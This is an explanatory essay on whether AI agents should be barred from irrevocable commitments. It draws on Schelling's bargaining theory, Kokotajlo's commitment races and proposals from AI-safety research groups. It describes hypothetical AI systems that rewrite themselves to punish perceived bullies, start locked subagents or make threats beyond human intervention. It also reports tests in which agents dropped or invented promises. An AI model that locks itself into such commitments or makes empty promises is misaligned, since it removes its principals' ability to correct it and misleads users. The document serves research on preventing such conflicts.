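# Restricting AI agents from making irrevocable commitments

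## What makes a commitment irrevocable

A person makes a commitment by binding themselves to a course of action, so that they can't back out or would lose something by doing so. An irrevocable commitment is one that nobody can cancel without an unbearable loss. Most of the theory of commitment concerns people, firms and governments, but it now also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as negotiating a price or moving money. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task, and its commitments may bind the principal too. Some researchers who study conflict between AI systems have therefore proposed that agents should keep their commitments revocable, should not lock themselves in through code or by altering themselves, and should leave it to humans to make binding commitments in advance.

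### Commitment, credibility, promises and threats

Andreou argues in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that some benefits of cooperation are out of reach for anyone who always chooses whatever is best at the moment. This answers the objection that a commitment adds nothing if the chosen option is already the best, and that keeping it seems irrational if another option is better. In her version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two bank robbers each face two years in prison on a firearms charge and ten more if convicted of the robbery. Each can take a year off his own sentence by giving evidence that would convict the other. If only one talks, he serves one year and his partner serves twelve. Talking saves a robber a year whatever his partner does, so both talk and serve eleven years each, when they would have served two each by keeping silent.

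Suppose one robber can bind himself to keep silent if, and only if, his partner does. The partner will then serve two years if he keeps silent and eleven if he talks, so he keeps silent. This is a conditional commitment, one that depends on what others do or have committed to. An unconditional commitment to silence would fail, because the partner could talk and serve one year instead of two.

The partner must also believe the arrangement. A commitment is credible when others believe its maker will carry it out. A precommitment is a commitment made before a situation arises, to shape how others will act in it. The robber's pledge is a precommitment if he makes it before the district attorney makes the offer.

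Promises and threats both rest on commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished them by who can release the person who is bound. A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who can waive it, as a lender can forgive a loan. A threat commits someone to a harmful act that he would rather not perform when the time comes, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents of wages. The target must not be able to release him, so he in effect binds himself to some third party, real or fictitious. A country that says it will fight if attacked may not need a commitment, because it may only be reporting what it would do anyway.

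Commitments also differ in how many parties have to agree. A company makes a unilateral commitment when it builds a plant useful for only one product, since it needs no one else's consent. A contract is multilateral because it takes effect only when all its parties consent. Unilateral commitments can add up to a multilateral one. For example, under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states make the same pledge.

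### Chicken and the steering wheel

Chicken is the standard model of how a commitment can win a conflict. Two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The table shows illustrative payoffs, with A's first in each cell and B's second.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, so in both stable outcomes one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Nothing in the table favours either outcome. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with a probability of one in ten. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) treats the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time.

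Suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, in full view of B. This removes the row in which A swerves. B can swerve and lose 1, or go straight and lose 10, so B swerves, and A wins by having given up an option. An article in the New Statesman lists this tactic with feigned drunkenness as a way in which it can be rational to appear irrational, though drunkenness is easier to fake than a missing wheel. Schelling's 1956 essay gives the example of a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, which leaves the other driver with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing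 it in practice.

*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence*, gives an ancient military example of an irrevocable commitment. The Greek general Xenophon, facing an attack, drew up his men with their backs to an impassable ravine so they could not retreat. When he had to charge a hill, he left the defenders a way to escape.

B does not have to be certain that A will go straight for swerving to be the better choice. If B thinks the chance is p, B's average payoff is −p from swerving and (1 − p) − 10p from going straight, so swerving is better once p is above one in ten. If the payoff from a crash were −1,000 instead of −10, swerving would be better once p was above one in a thousand. A threat of something terrible can therefore work even when it is not very credible, although Schelling pointed out that the size of a threat may also be the reason nobody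 believes it.

This assumes that B can still steer. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels before looking at what the other has done, they have made incompatible commitments and they crash. Researchers call a situation a commitment race when each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done.

### Who can cancel, for how long, and at what cost

Throwing away the wheel is an extreme case, and most commitments leave some way out. In a more typical example from Schelling, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the papers. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

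How firmly the bet binds the buyer depends first on how much the buyer would lose by breaking it. With a stake of only $2,000, the seller could have held out for nearly $18,000, and the buyer would still have come out slightly ahead after paying both the price and the forfeit. The same reasoning applies in Chicken if A keeps the wheel but posts a bond, losing f points by swerving. If A thinks B will go straight with probability q, A's expected payoff is (1 − q) − 10q from going straight and −q − f from swerving. A therefore goes straight as long as q is below (1 + f)/10. That threshold is 10 per cent without a bond and 40 per cent with a bond of 3. With any bond above 9, A goes straight whatever B does, just as if A had thrown the wheel away. The definition of an irrevocable commitment refers to a bearable cost because a right to cancel is useless in practice if using it costs more than anyone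 would pay.

Whether a commitment is irrevocable also depends on who can cancel it. In Schelling's example, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. If everyone concerned can join the negotiation, the outcome is as open as it was before the bet. The bet binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach, so Schelling suggested betting with many people at once, which would make it too expensive to gather them all. He also imagined firms that buy up such claims and depend for their business on a reputation for never renegotiating. An AI agent's commitment might be cancelled by the agent, its principal, the other party, a court or whoever administers the software. If the agent cannot withdraw an order but its principal can, the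 commitment is still revocable.

The last dimension is time. A commitment is in effect irrevocable if nobody can cancel it when cancelling would help. Schelling's buyer could instead be an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The board can raise the limit at its next meeting, but nobody can raise it during the negotiation. American negotiators are in much the same position when a statute fixes their terms and Congress will not reconvene in time to change it. For software that trades within seconds, a right of cancellation that takes a person a day to exercise may be useless.

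A revocable commitment is one that a named party can cancel within a stated time at a bearable loss. If any of these conditions is missing, the commitment is closer to irrevocable and more useful as a threat. Schelling warned that any loophole the threatened party can see makes a threat less credible. *The Art of Commitment* discusses the American Department of Defense's principle that the country should have plenty of options in answering an enemy's moves. Schelling wrote that this is a good principle, but so is the contrary principle "that certain options are an embarrassment".

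### Irrevocable commitments and irreversible acts

An irreversible act is one that nobody can undo. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file has done something irreversible and perhaps very harmful, but it has not bound anyone's future choices, except that nobody can use the file. If the file held the only key that could stop a scheduled payment, deleting it would also make a commitment, because it would remove the agent's or its principal's option to stop the payment.

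A commitment can also be irrevocable when the individual actions it involves are reversible. A payment program that nobody can switch off is an irrevocable commitment, even if each payment is small and the recipient could send it back. Some of the oldest commitment tactics are irreversible acts chosen for their effect on later choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and its enemy knows this. A safeguard that only asks an agent to confirm destructive actions would catch a deletion but could miss the payment program, because its first step may look like an ordinary transfer.

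### How an AI agent could bind itself

An agent has several ways of binding itself, and some of them are as old as commerce.

- It can sign a contract in its principal's name, so that a court may order damages if the principal does not perform.
- It can put money or goods in escrow, which means handing them to a third party who releases them once agreed conditions hold.
- It can place assets in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves them when coded conditions come true.
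- It can start a locked subagent, a second agent whose instructions neither of the two can alter, and leave the decision to it.
- It can change itself, for instance by rewriting its own code or standing instructions so that it will later refuse an option it would otherwise have taken.

The locked subagent has human precedents. Schelling described negotiators whose instructions they visibly cannot change, and agents whose salary depends on carrying out a threat while someone else bears any further losses. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay that grew out of discussions at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, adds an example from economics. A manager whose only job is to keep a company in its market, whatever the profits, will fight off a new competitor when the owners might have given way. The arrangement helps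 only if outsiders already believe that the manager's incentives are fixed.

Software might be able to commit itself more firmly than people can. A program can run unchanged for years, and it can erase a secret, which no person can do at will. Others can also inspect its code, and game theorists have worked out how two programs that read each other's source code could cooperate where two strangers would not. One reader of the essay proposed in a comment that an agent that cannot interpret another's neural network could still test it by running a copy in invented situations, including some that offer a chance to betray, and watching what it does.

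The essay is more doubtful. It assumes that advanced AI may resemble today's large trained networks, whose inner workings are hard to read, and it notes that researchers still cannot fully explain the 302 neurons of a well-studied roundworm. People share an evolutionary history that equipped them to judge one another, while two AI systems with different training may have less in common. Even an AI that allows inspection could have arranged something in its surroundings beforehand. Simple automatic devices are easier to check, but they suit destructive threats better than complicated trades. These doubts concern credibility more than firmness. An agent can lock itself in without being able to prove it to anyone, in which case its commitment is irrevocable but not credible, and it has given up its freedom to change course without gaining anything.

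### Four cases on the scale

| Case | Who can cancel | Until when | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable booking | The agent or its principal | The refund deadline | None, or a small fee |
| Contract with a penalty | The principal, or the other party by waiver | Usually until performance is due | The penalty |
| Immutable escrow | Nobody, once the deposit is in | No cancellation period | No payment buys a release |
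| Automatic retaliation system | Nobody, once the trigger has fired | The trigger, if its builders kept an off switch | No payment stops it |

The booking is barely binding. The penalty contract's place in the table depends on the amounts involved. A $50 penalty on a $10,000 order is little more than a fee for changing one's mind, while a penalty that would bankrupt the principal belongs near the bottom of the table.

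The escrow in the third row is a program that no one can alter, so it is irrevocable by the definition used here. But the agent can lose only what it deposited, and the recipient can choose to send the money back. Schelling calls this kind of loss a "transfer cost" because one side gains what the other loses, which leaves them something to bargain over.

Retaliation destroys things without transferring anything. The usual example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to deter, it no longer serves its purpose and both sides have an interest in undoing it, though they may disagree about how. A system that fires without a human decision removes the time in which they could try to undo the threat.

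## Why agents may bind themselves too early

If both drivers in a game of Chicken throw out their steering wheels, each hoping to be first, they will crash. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that advanced AI systems could end up in the same position, with far more at stake, by binding themselves before they know much about each other.

### From yielding to racing

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose whatever has the best expected consequences from now on and give no weight to how their options came about. If someone unfairly threatens such an agent, it ignores the unfairness and only compares what will happen if it gives in or refuses.

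An agent of this kind gives in to any threat it believes, unless giving in would invite enough further threats to make resistance worthwhile. Kokotajlo calls such agents "cowards", and also "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. In everyday life, reputation limits both tendencies. For example, a child may refuse to hand over lunch money today to avoid losing it every day. Reputation matters less when one encounter has higher stakes than all the later ones combined.

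Suppose two such agents have to divide something. If A commits to a demand and B learns of it before choosing, B will adapt, and vice versa. Each therefore gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. The same is true in defence, since a potential victim who has committed never to give in is a poor target, but only if the other party learns of that commitment before committing to its threat.

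An agent that waits can learn more about the other party, and about bargaining in general, and so make a better commitment. Kokotajlo accepts that agents would consider this, but he argues that the advantage of going first would still push them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking most of a growing pot or passing it on. Both do better if they keep passing, but each would like to take the pot one turn before the other does. If both apply this reasoning to every turn, working back from the last, the first player takes the pot at the start, when it is smallest.

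Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself when it knows least. By the time two AI systems meet, they may be much wiser than people and still be carrying out commitments they made before they were that wise.

### "First" means first to be known

This argument depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order in which they act. Suppose A locks in a demand on Monday and B locks one in on Friday without having heard of A's. A gains nothing from acting first, because its demand did not affect B's choice. The two are in the same position as drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Suppose instead that B reads A's code on Monday, works out that A will lock in a demand on Friday, and immediately changes its own plans to accommodate it. A then wins even though it commits four days after B changes its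 plans.

An agent may therefore gain by not learning what the other side has committed to. A reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that a commitment is useless if the other side cannot see it, so a driver could defeat the tactic of throwing out the steering wheel by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear one, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is rather like making a commitment, because the driver has decided to act on existing beliefs whatever the other driver does. Two blindfolded drivers who each expect the other to swerve will still crash.

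### Two definitions of bullying

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems with defensive aims think briefly about game theory, and each then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

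Both standards are well-known definitions of a reasonable bargain. The Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Both solutions give each party half when the parties are in identical positions, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose A and B have 100 units of some resource to divide, get nothing if they fail to agree, and B has no use for more than 50 units. The Nash solution is 50 units each, because that division makes the product of their gains largest. But A could have hoped for 100 units and B for only 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, or about 67 units to 33. If A has adopted Kalai-Smorodinsky and B has adopted Nash, their demands add up to 117 units and each regards the other as a bully. They would have avoided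 this conflict if both had adopted the same standard, whichever it was.

Threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that the same would be true of AI systems. Few people could stay determined to punish someone for their whole lives, but an AI might only have to alter its code. Some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against than people are. Reputation might also restrain them less, for instance if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. And people do fight ruinous wars, especially where there is no authority above them. Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and was not certain that the problem was big.

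### Dividing a pie of 100

A simple model shows when agents gain by racing to commit. Two agents, A and B, divide a pie of 100. Each can either wait or lock in a demand of d, where d is more than 50. If both wait, they split the pie equally. If only one locks in its demand, it gets d and the other gets the remaining 100 − d. If both lock in, their incompatible demands lead to conflict and each loses c.

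| | B waits | B locks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 100 − d, d |
| A locks | d, 100 − d | −c, −c |

Suppose A thinks B will lock with probability p. A's expected payoff is (1 − p)d − pc from locking and 50(1 − p) + (100 − d)p from waiting. Locking is better when

p < (d − 50) / (50 + c).

If A is sure that B will wait, p is zero and A should lock, so it isn't stable for both to wait. If A is sure that B will lock, A should wait. As in Chicken, there are two stable outcomes in which only one side gives way, and a symmetric equilibrium in which each agent locks with a probability equal to the threshold.

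| Demand d | Cost of conflict c | Chance that each locks | Chance of conflict | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 80 | 0 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 80 | 50 | 30% | 9% | 41 |

Both agents would get 50 if they could trust each other to wait. When a lock brings only 60, the temptation is small and they lose little by racing. When it brings 80, they destroy the pie more than a third of the time and each gets 32 on average.

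The last row is more encouraging. When conflict is more harmful, both agents are more cautious, and their average payoff rises from 32 to 41. This gives some support to the view that agents would avoid conflict if it were terrible enough. However, the result depends on each agent correctly judging how likely the other is to lock. With a demand of 80 and a loss of 50 from conflict, locking is the better choice if that chance is below 30 per cent. If each agent puts it at 20 per cent, both will lock, and each will lose 50 in the resulting conflict. Each acted sensibly on its estimate, but the estimates were wrong because the other agent was reasoning the same way. More investigation might have corrected the mistake, but an agent in a race has a reason not to investigate.

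In this simplified model, the agents can't choose the size of their demand, never meet again, and can't back down once they have both locked. Economists have studied what happens when some of these assumptions change.

### Commitment in the economics of bargaining

In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, two parties make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party learns the penalty it would face for backing down, then decides whether to do so. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises Crawford's result that disagreement can occur, and that if a high penalty is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. This is surprising because commitments that are probably easy to revoke sound harmless. One way to understand this is that an aggressive demand then carries little risk, since the two parties will rarely both get stuck. But if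 both make aggressive demands, sometimes neither will back down.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) studied parties who can try to bind themselves for a small fee. They repeatedly ruled out any strategy that does worse than another whatever the other party does. If attempts at commitment never fail, three outcomes remain: one party takes the whole gain, the other party takes it, or there is a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds only with probability q, a single outcome remains, and it leads to conflict with probability q². Conflict would therefore occur 81 per cent of the time if attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent of the time if they succeed half the time.

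In the pie model, suppose an agent demands the whole pie and loses only the pie in a conflict, so that d is 100 and c is 0. The threshold for p is then 1, so locking is worthwhile if there is any chance that the other agent has not locked. There is always such a chance when attempts to lock can fail. Both agents therefore try to lock, and they come into conflict whenever both succeed.

This result also has limits. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the clash may be unavoidable if the parties can attempt commitments only before negotiating and those attempts might fail. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, point to models in which everyone knows what backing down would cost and each party can choose to pay it. In those models, the parties reach an efficient agreement, and commitment typically affects only who gets how much. In Dutta's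 later *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the cost of conceding depends on the demands themselves. A modest demand weakens the opponent's commitment by leaving the opponent room to back down, and bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. The economics therefore supports a warning about commitments that parties make blindly and cannot easily leave more than it supports a warning about commitment in general.

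Chlaß and Miettinen also tested how people behave when their commitments are irrevocable. Pairs of participants had 12 euros to divide. The proposer suggested a division, and the responder set the minimum he or she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. A purely self-interested responder should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer no better off than with no deal. In another version, both could bind themselves at the same time.

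The players could have raced to commit, but they mostly used commitments to secure an equal split. Responders mostly committed to about half of the money. When both sides could commit, responders stayed even closer to half, and proposers also committed to half, although the theory gave them no reason to commit. In late rounds, pairs in both versions lost almost no money through disagreement, while pairs playing without commitments still lost some.

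This counts against the idea that any chance to make irrevocable commitments leads to conflict. But the participants already shared a standard, an equal split of 12 euros, while the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example go to war because they have different standards. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which proposers conceded more when the responder's commitment was credible, which supports the first step of the race argument.

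### Becoming updateless

An agent is updateless if it follows the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts, even after it has learned them. The standard example is a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, someone asks you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, because it loses $100 half the time and gains $1,000 the other half. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains you nothing. An ordinary agent would therefore like to commit to paying before the toss, and will refuse to pay if it hasn't. An updateless agent pays even if it never specifically committed to this bet.

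Kokotajlo observes that becoming updateless is like making a large number of commitments at once. The agent will judge every later choice by the beliefs it held when it became updateless, including choices in situations it had not thought of. If it believed then that most other agents give in to demands, its policy may be to demand 80 out of every 100. It will keep to this policy even when it meets an agent that has locked in the same demand and can see that conflict will follow. Becoming updateless too soon may therefore be worse than committing to one bad contract, because the agent may repeat its mistake wherever the same beliefs apply.

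The incentive not to learn extends to thinking. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that an agent can learn about its opponent just by reasoning about what the opponent is likely to do. If the agent's choice then depends on its conclusion, the opponent may be able to predict this and exploit it. An agent might therefore stop thinking and commit to an aggressive policy while its opinions are still vague. Soto describes this as a trade-off between the benefits of information and of being hard to manipulate. The agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

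An agent could take account of some kinds of fact and disregard others, and Soto thinks some parts of bargaining theory may turn out to be safe to explore. But the agent would have to judge which parts were safe before exploring them. Kokotajlo recalled that when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he was later glad he had been unable to bind himself to it.

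### Would capable agents race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and works on decision theory, replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. In his example, he and another person are dividing $10, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below five in six. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so they would gain nothing by demanding $6, however early they committed to it.

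In the pie model with c at zero, this policy means accepting a demand for 80 with a probability just below 62.5 per cent. The agent making the demand would then expect slightly less than the 50 it would get from an equal split. If that agent has already locked in its demand, an agent following the policy gets about 12.5 on average, when it could have had 20 by giving in. It accepts that loss so that other agents have no reason to make such demands.

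Kokotajlo largely agreed that rational agents would cope. By his definition, Yudkowsky's agent is not a consequentialist, because it sometimes refuses an offer that would leave it better off. But he worried that the AI systems people build might not reason this way. Their designers might use standard decision theories, or a system might pick up ideas early on about how to behave and get caught in a race to commit before it knew better.

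Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, made the deeper objection that refusing unfair demands deters only agents that choose their demands in response to the refusal policy. An agent with such a policy doesn't adjust it to suit others, because doing so would make the agent exploitable, and another agent could refuse to adjust its own, larger demand for the same reason. Soto added that the other agent could also punish any standard of fairness that differs from its own, to push everyone else towards its standard. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would bargain in a way that gave neither side a reason to try to outwit the other. Soto agreed that this was possible but saw no reason to think it likely.

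The decision theorist Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that it had a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution would need, and had not meant to suggest he could derive one.

A more general argument for optimism is that intelligent agents should find a way to avoid an outcome that is bad for all of them. DiGiovanni accepts this for problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and need only a way to ensure it, which two programs could do by reading each other's code. Dividing a pie is different, because the two sides want different agreements. Greater intelligence helps each agent press for the agreement it prefers, but doesn't guarantee that they will settle on the same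 one. Agents may also risk a conflict that they know would leave everyone worse off, if they care little about the losses or are confident that the other side will give way.

Yudkowsky had also suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to settle. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair, then offers a series of alternatives that are progressively worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until the two series meet. The agents waste some of the available value but avoid a fight, and neither gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that an agent might refuse to take part. An agent confident that the other side will back down rather than fight may not want a fallback that would let the other side demand more.

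*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, is the most direct attempt to dismiss the problem. It argues that agents face no real time pressure. An agent only has to commit before it learns the other side's commitment, usually by simulating the other agent, and before it has done so much computation that the other side can no longer simulate it. Both agents can therefore work out a moderate demand and commit to it before reading each other's commitments.

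The author added a rule to limit the damage if the agents' demands add up to slightly more than the whole. Suppose each agent demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each has committed to destroy whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If they start with 50 per cent each, the rule leaves both with 47 per cent, so together they lose 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it. The further penalty is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting one that asked for only 30, and would still keep 49 if it met one that demanded 51.

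Within days the author had doubts. The first was that an agent might accurately imagine the other side by accident while still deciding what to commit to, though the author still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. The second was more serious. Suppose an agent adds an exception to its commitment, saying that it will give in to anyone who locked in a demand without knowing about the exception. This saves the agent from some conflicts, and it seems to give nobody a reason to lock in a demand, because anyone who knows about the exception can't benefit from it. But if careful agents adopt the exception, agents that locked in large demands without thinking win, and the race to lock in demands resumes. The author called the flaw "potentially fatal", but still thought the scheme might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

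A reader of that post suggested that refusing an unfair demand might still work, because it punishes the earlier decision to become immovable. If enough agents refused, fewer would make that decision. The author thought this might be right, but it requires future refusals to influence agents when they decide whether to commit. A simple agent that commits early may not be able to foresee those refusals.

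Competition might also weed out reckless agents. Soto compares an agent that stakes everything on its early beliefs to a gambler who bets too much on each round and tends to go broke sooner than a cautious one. But agents that always adapt to others may lose most of what they have to those that don't, so it is unclear which kind would last. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences would end up handling this trade-off the same way.

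The disagreement is narrower than it may appear. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and Kokotajlo came to expect that advanced AI systems would get along better than people do. Kokotajlo also noted that the incentive to make aggressive commitments reverses if an agent expects to meet many others that resist exploitation, since it would then waste resources on fights. Both still regard the risk as serious, partly because of timing. DiGiovanni points out that an AI system could be powerful enough to take part in high-stakes bargaining well before it was good at it, and that the people in charge might already have made bad commitments on its behalf.

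## The proposed limits and the argument for them

The danger of commitment races gives AI developers a reason to restrict what their agents can commit to. A developer could ban some commitments, require a person to approve them, or train its agents to think more carefully before making them. Researchers have suggested versions of all three approaches, but none of the proposals below makes all three absolute rules.

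### Who has proposed what

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked which kinds of research could help prevent conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems that match people at most mental work. One part of their series, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, proposes an "overseer's manual" to guide the people supervising an AI on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage. While AGI is at an early stage, supervisors might try to prevent some kinds, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences, because it could start a race to commit between two systems that had never interacted.

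The manual is meant to start early AI systems off in what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a "basin of attraction of good bargaining", where their first ideas about bargaining are good enough that further thought should improve them. This would not require solving the theory of bargaining. A system whose first ideas are bad enough may lock itself into a catastrophic commitment before it can correct them. Clifton and colleagues also want research into training methods that do not select for inflexible commitments.

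They considered the opposite approach, making AI systems better at credible commitment, and doubted that it would reduce conflict. Even if perfect credibility would end some conflicts, a partial improvement could encourage more threats. Suppose some agents make 20 threats, their targets refuse half, and the agents carry out one in five of the refused threats. Two threats then end in harm. If better commitment devices lead the agents to make 100 threats, and the targets refuse only a fifth but the agents carry out every refused threat, 20 end in harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some of its internal modelling supports this concern.

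Another worry is that the assistants people may soon use every day could compete to commit first. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) imagine two friends, Rita and Robert, whose assistants must choose a restaurant. Rita likes Japanese food, Robert likes Italian, and the town has only a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria. If Rita's assistant books the sushi restaurant a split second earlier and won't change the booking, Robert's has to go along with it. The assistants that serve their users best will therefore be those that commit "the fastest and the hardest", which could lead to an arms race between rival products. Robert may feel coerced and come to trust Rita less, and they may not realise that the assistant is to blame. This matters little for a dinner, but would matter more if Rita and Robert were elected representatives dividing public funds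 between schools and social care.

Gabriel and colleagues don't propose a limit in response. They also describe benefits of commitment, such as the cooperation that smart contracts could guarantee in complicated deals over trade or carbon credits.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, come closer to proposing a rule. They want researchers to set out the domains in which AI agents may make commitments, and the kinds they may make. They also suggest that people should always have some part in high-stakes decisions, and cite efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. Another recommendation is headed "Limiting Commitment Power", but it calls for agents that can keep their commitments when circumstances change and renegotiate them fairly when necessary. Such agents would be less rigid, but they might be able to make more commitments.

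In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk proposed a narrower aim of stopping AI systems from making commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave each better off whatever their original strategies were. It focuses on clear failures of this kind, partly because a broader attempt to change how AI systems bargain could delay beneficial commitments. The Center also warns that a strict rule could backfire. If a developer forbade its AI to change its own values without human approval, and a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not make even a change meant to reduce the harm from threats. The Center suggests an exception for this case.

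The most practical version comes from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They recommend that an agent get its principal's explicit approval before committing to an irreversible or high-value transaction. They also recommend cancellation periods for high-value commitments, but note that these work only at human speed. But to guard against deceptive bargaining, such as an agent claiming to have finished a job that it hasn't, their list of safeguards also includes smart contracts and other ways for agents to make enforceable promises. Enforceability protects against dishonest agents, but it also makes smart contracts dangerous in a commitment race.

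| Proposal | Keep commitments revocable | No lock-in through code or self-modification | Leave binding precommitments to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifton and colleagues | Implicit: training should not select for inflexible commitments | Implicit: AI systems should avoid early lock-in | Absent, though overseers would guide the AI's reasoning |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Absent | Absent: smart contracts count as a benefit | Absent |
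| Hammond and colleagues | Implicit: agents should be able to renegotiate | Absent, though some kinds of commitment might be off limits | Partly explicit: people stay involved when stakes are high |
| Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 plans | Implicit, for commitments that shut out better bargains | Implicit, for the same commitments | Absent |
| Reid and colleagues | Explicit, for high-value commitments | Absent: smart contracts count as a safeguard | Partly explicit: the principal approves irreversible or high-value transactions |

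The ban on lock-in has the least support, since none of these proposals states it outright and two of them favour smart contracts.

No AI developer appears to have adopted any of the three limits as a rule about commitments. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk was still planning how to persuade technical staff at AI companies that the problem mattered, and it did not intend to ask for expensive changes to training. The closest existing practice is the approval checkpoint, where the software running an agent pauses for a person's approval before certain actions. Developers may have seen little need for a rule so far. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that agents with the power to make commitments were not yet widespread.

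### The argument in six premises

The reasons these researchers give can be combined into a single argument:

1. AI agents can bind themselves unusually firmly.
2. They have reason to do so early, before they know much about each other.
3. A mistake that an agent locks in can be catastrophic.
4. Alignment and greater capability will not prevent such mistakes by default.
5. Limits that people set now would affect the more capable systems that come later.
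6. The limits would do more good than harm.

If all six are true, people should restrict the commitments that AI agents can make.

In recent tests, some agents held to their promises too firmly and others too loosely. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in simulated workplace group chats where only the person who had received a promise was entitled to waive it. Smaller models kept their promises even after that person had released them. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models took up a promise again if a bystander told them to. The chats were scripted and entirely in English, so agents in real workplaces might behave differently.

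*Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with a simpler failure, in which an agent promises a user something it can't deliver. For example, an agent that promises to send a reminder tomorrow has not committed to anything if no program will be running then to send it. The paper separately measures promises that the agent could keep only by first taking some enabling step, such as calling a tool.

To make their promises firmly binding, today's agents therefore need something outside the model, such as an enforceable contract, money in escrow or a program that runs unattended. The premise is more plausible for agents with access to such devices, which their principals may have a motive to provide. Hammond and colleagues point out that some threats may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives principals a reason to leave those threats to an AI.

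The tests also show a problem with the first limit. An agent that abandons a promise whenever anyone, not just a named party, tells it to is unreliable, and an opponent could exploit this.

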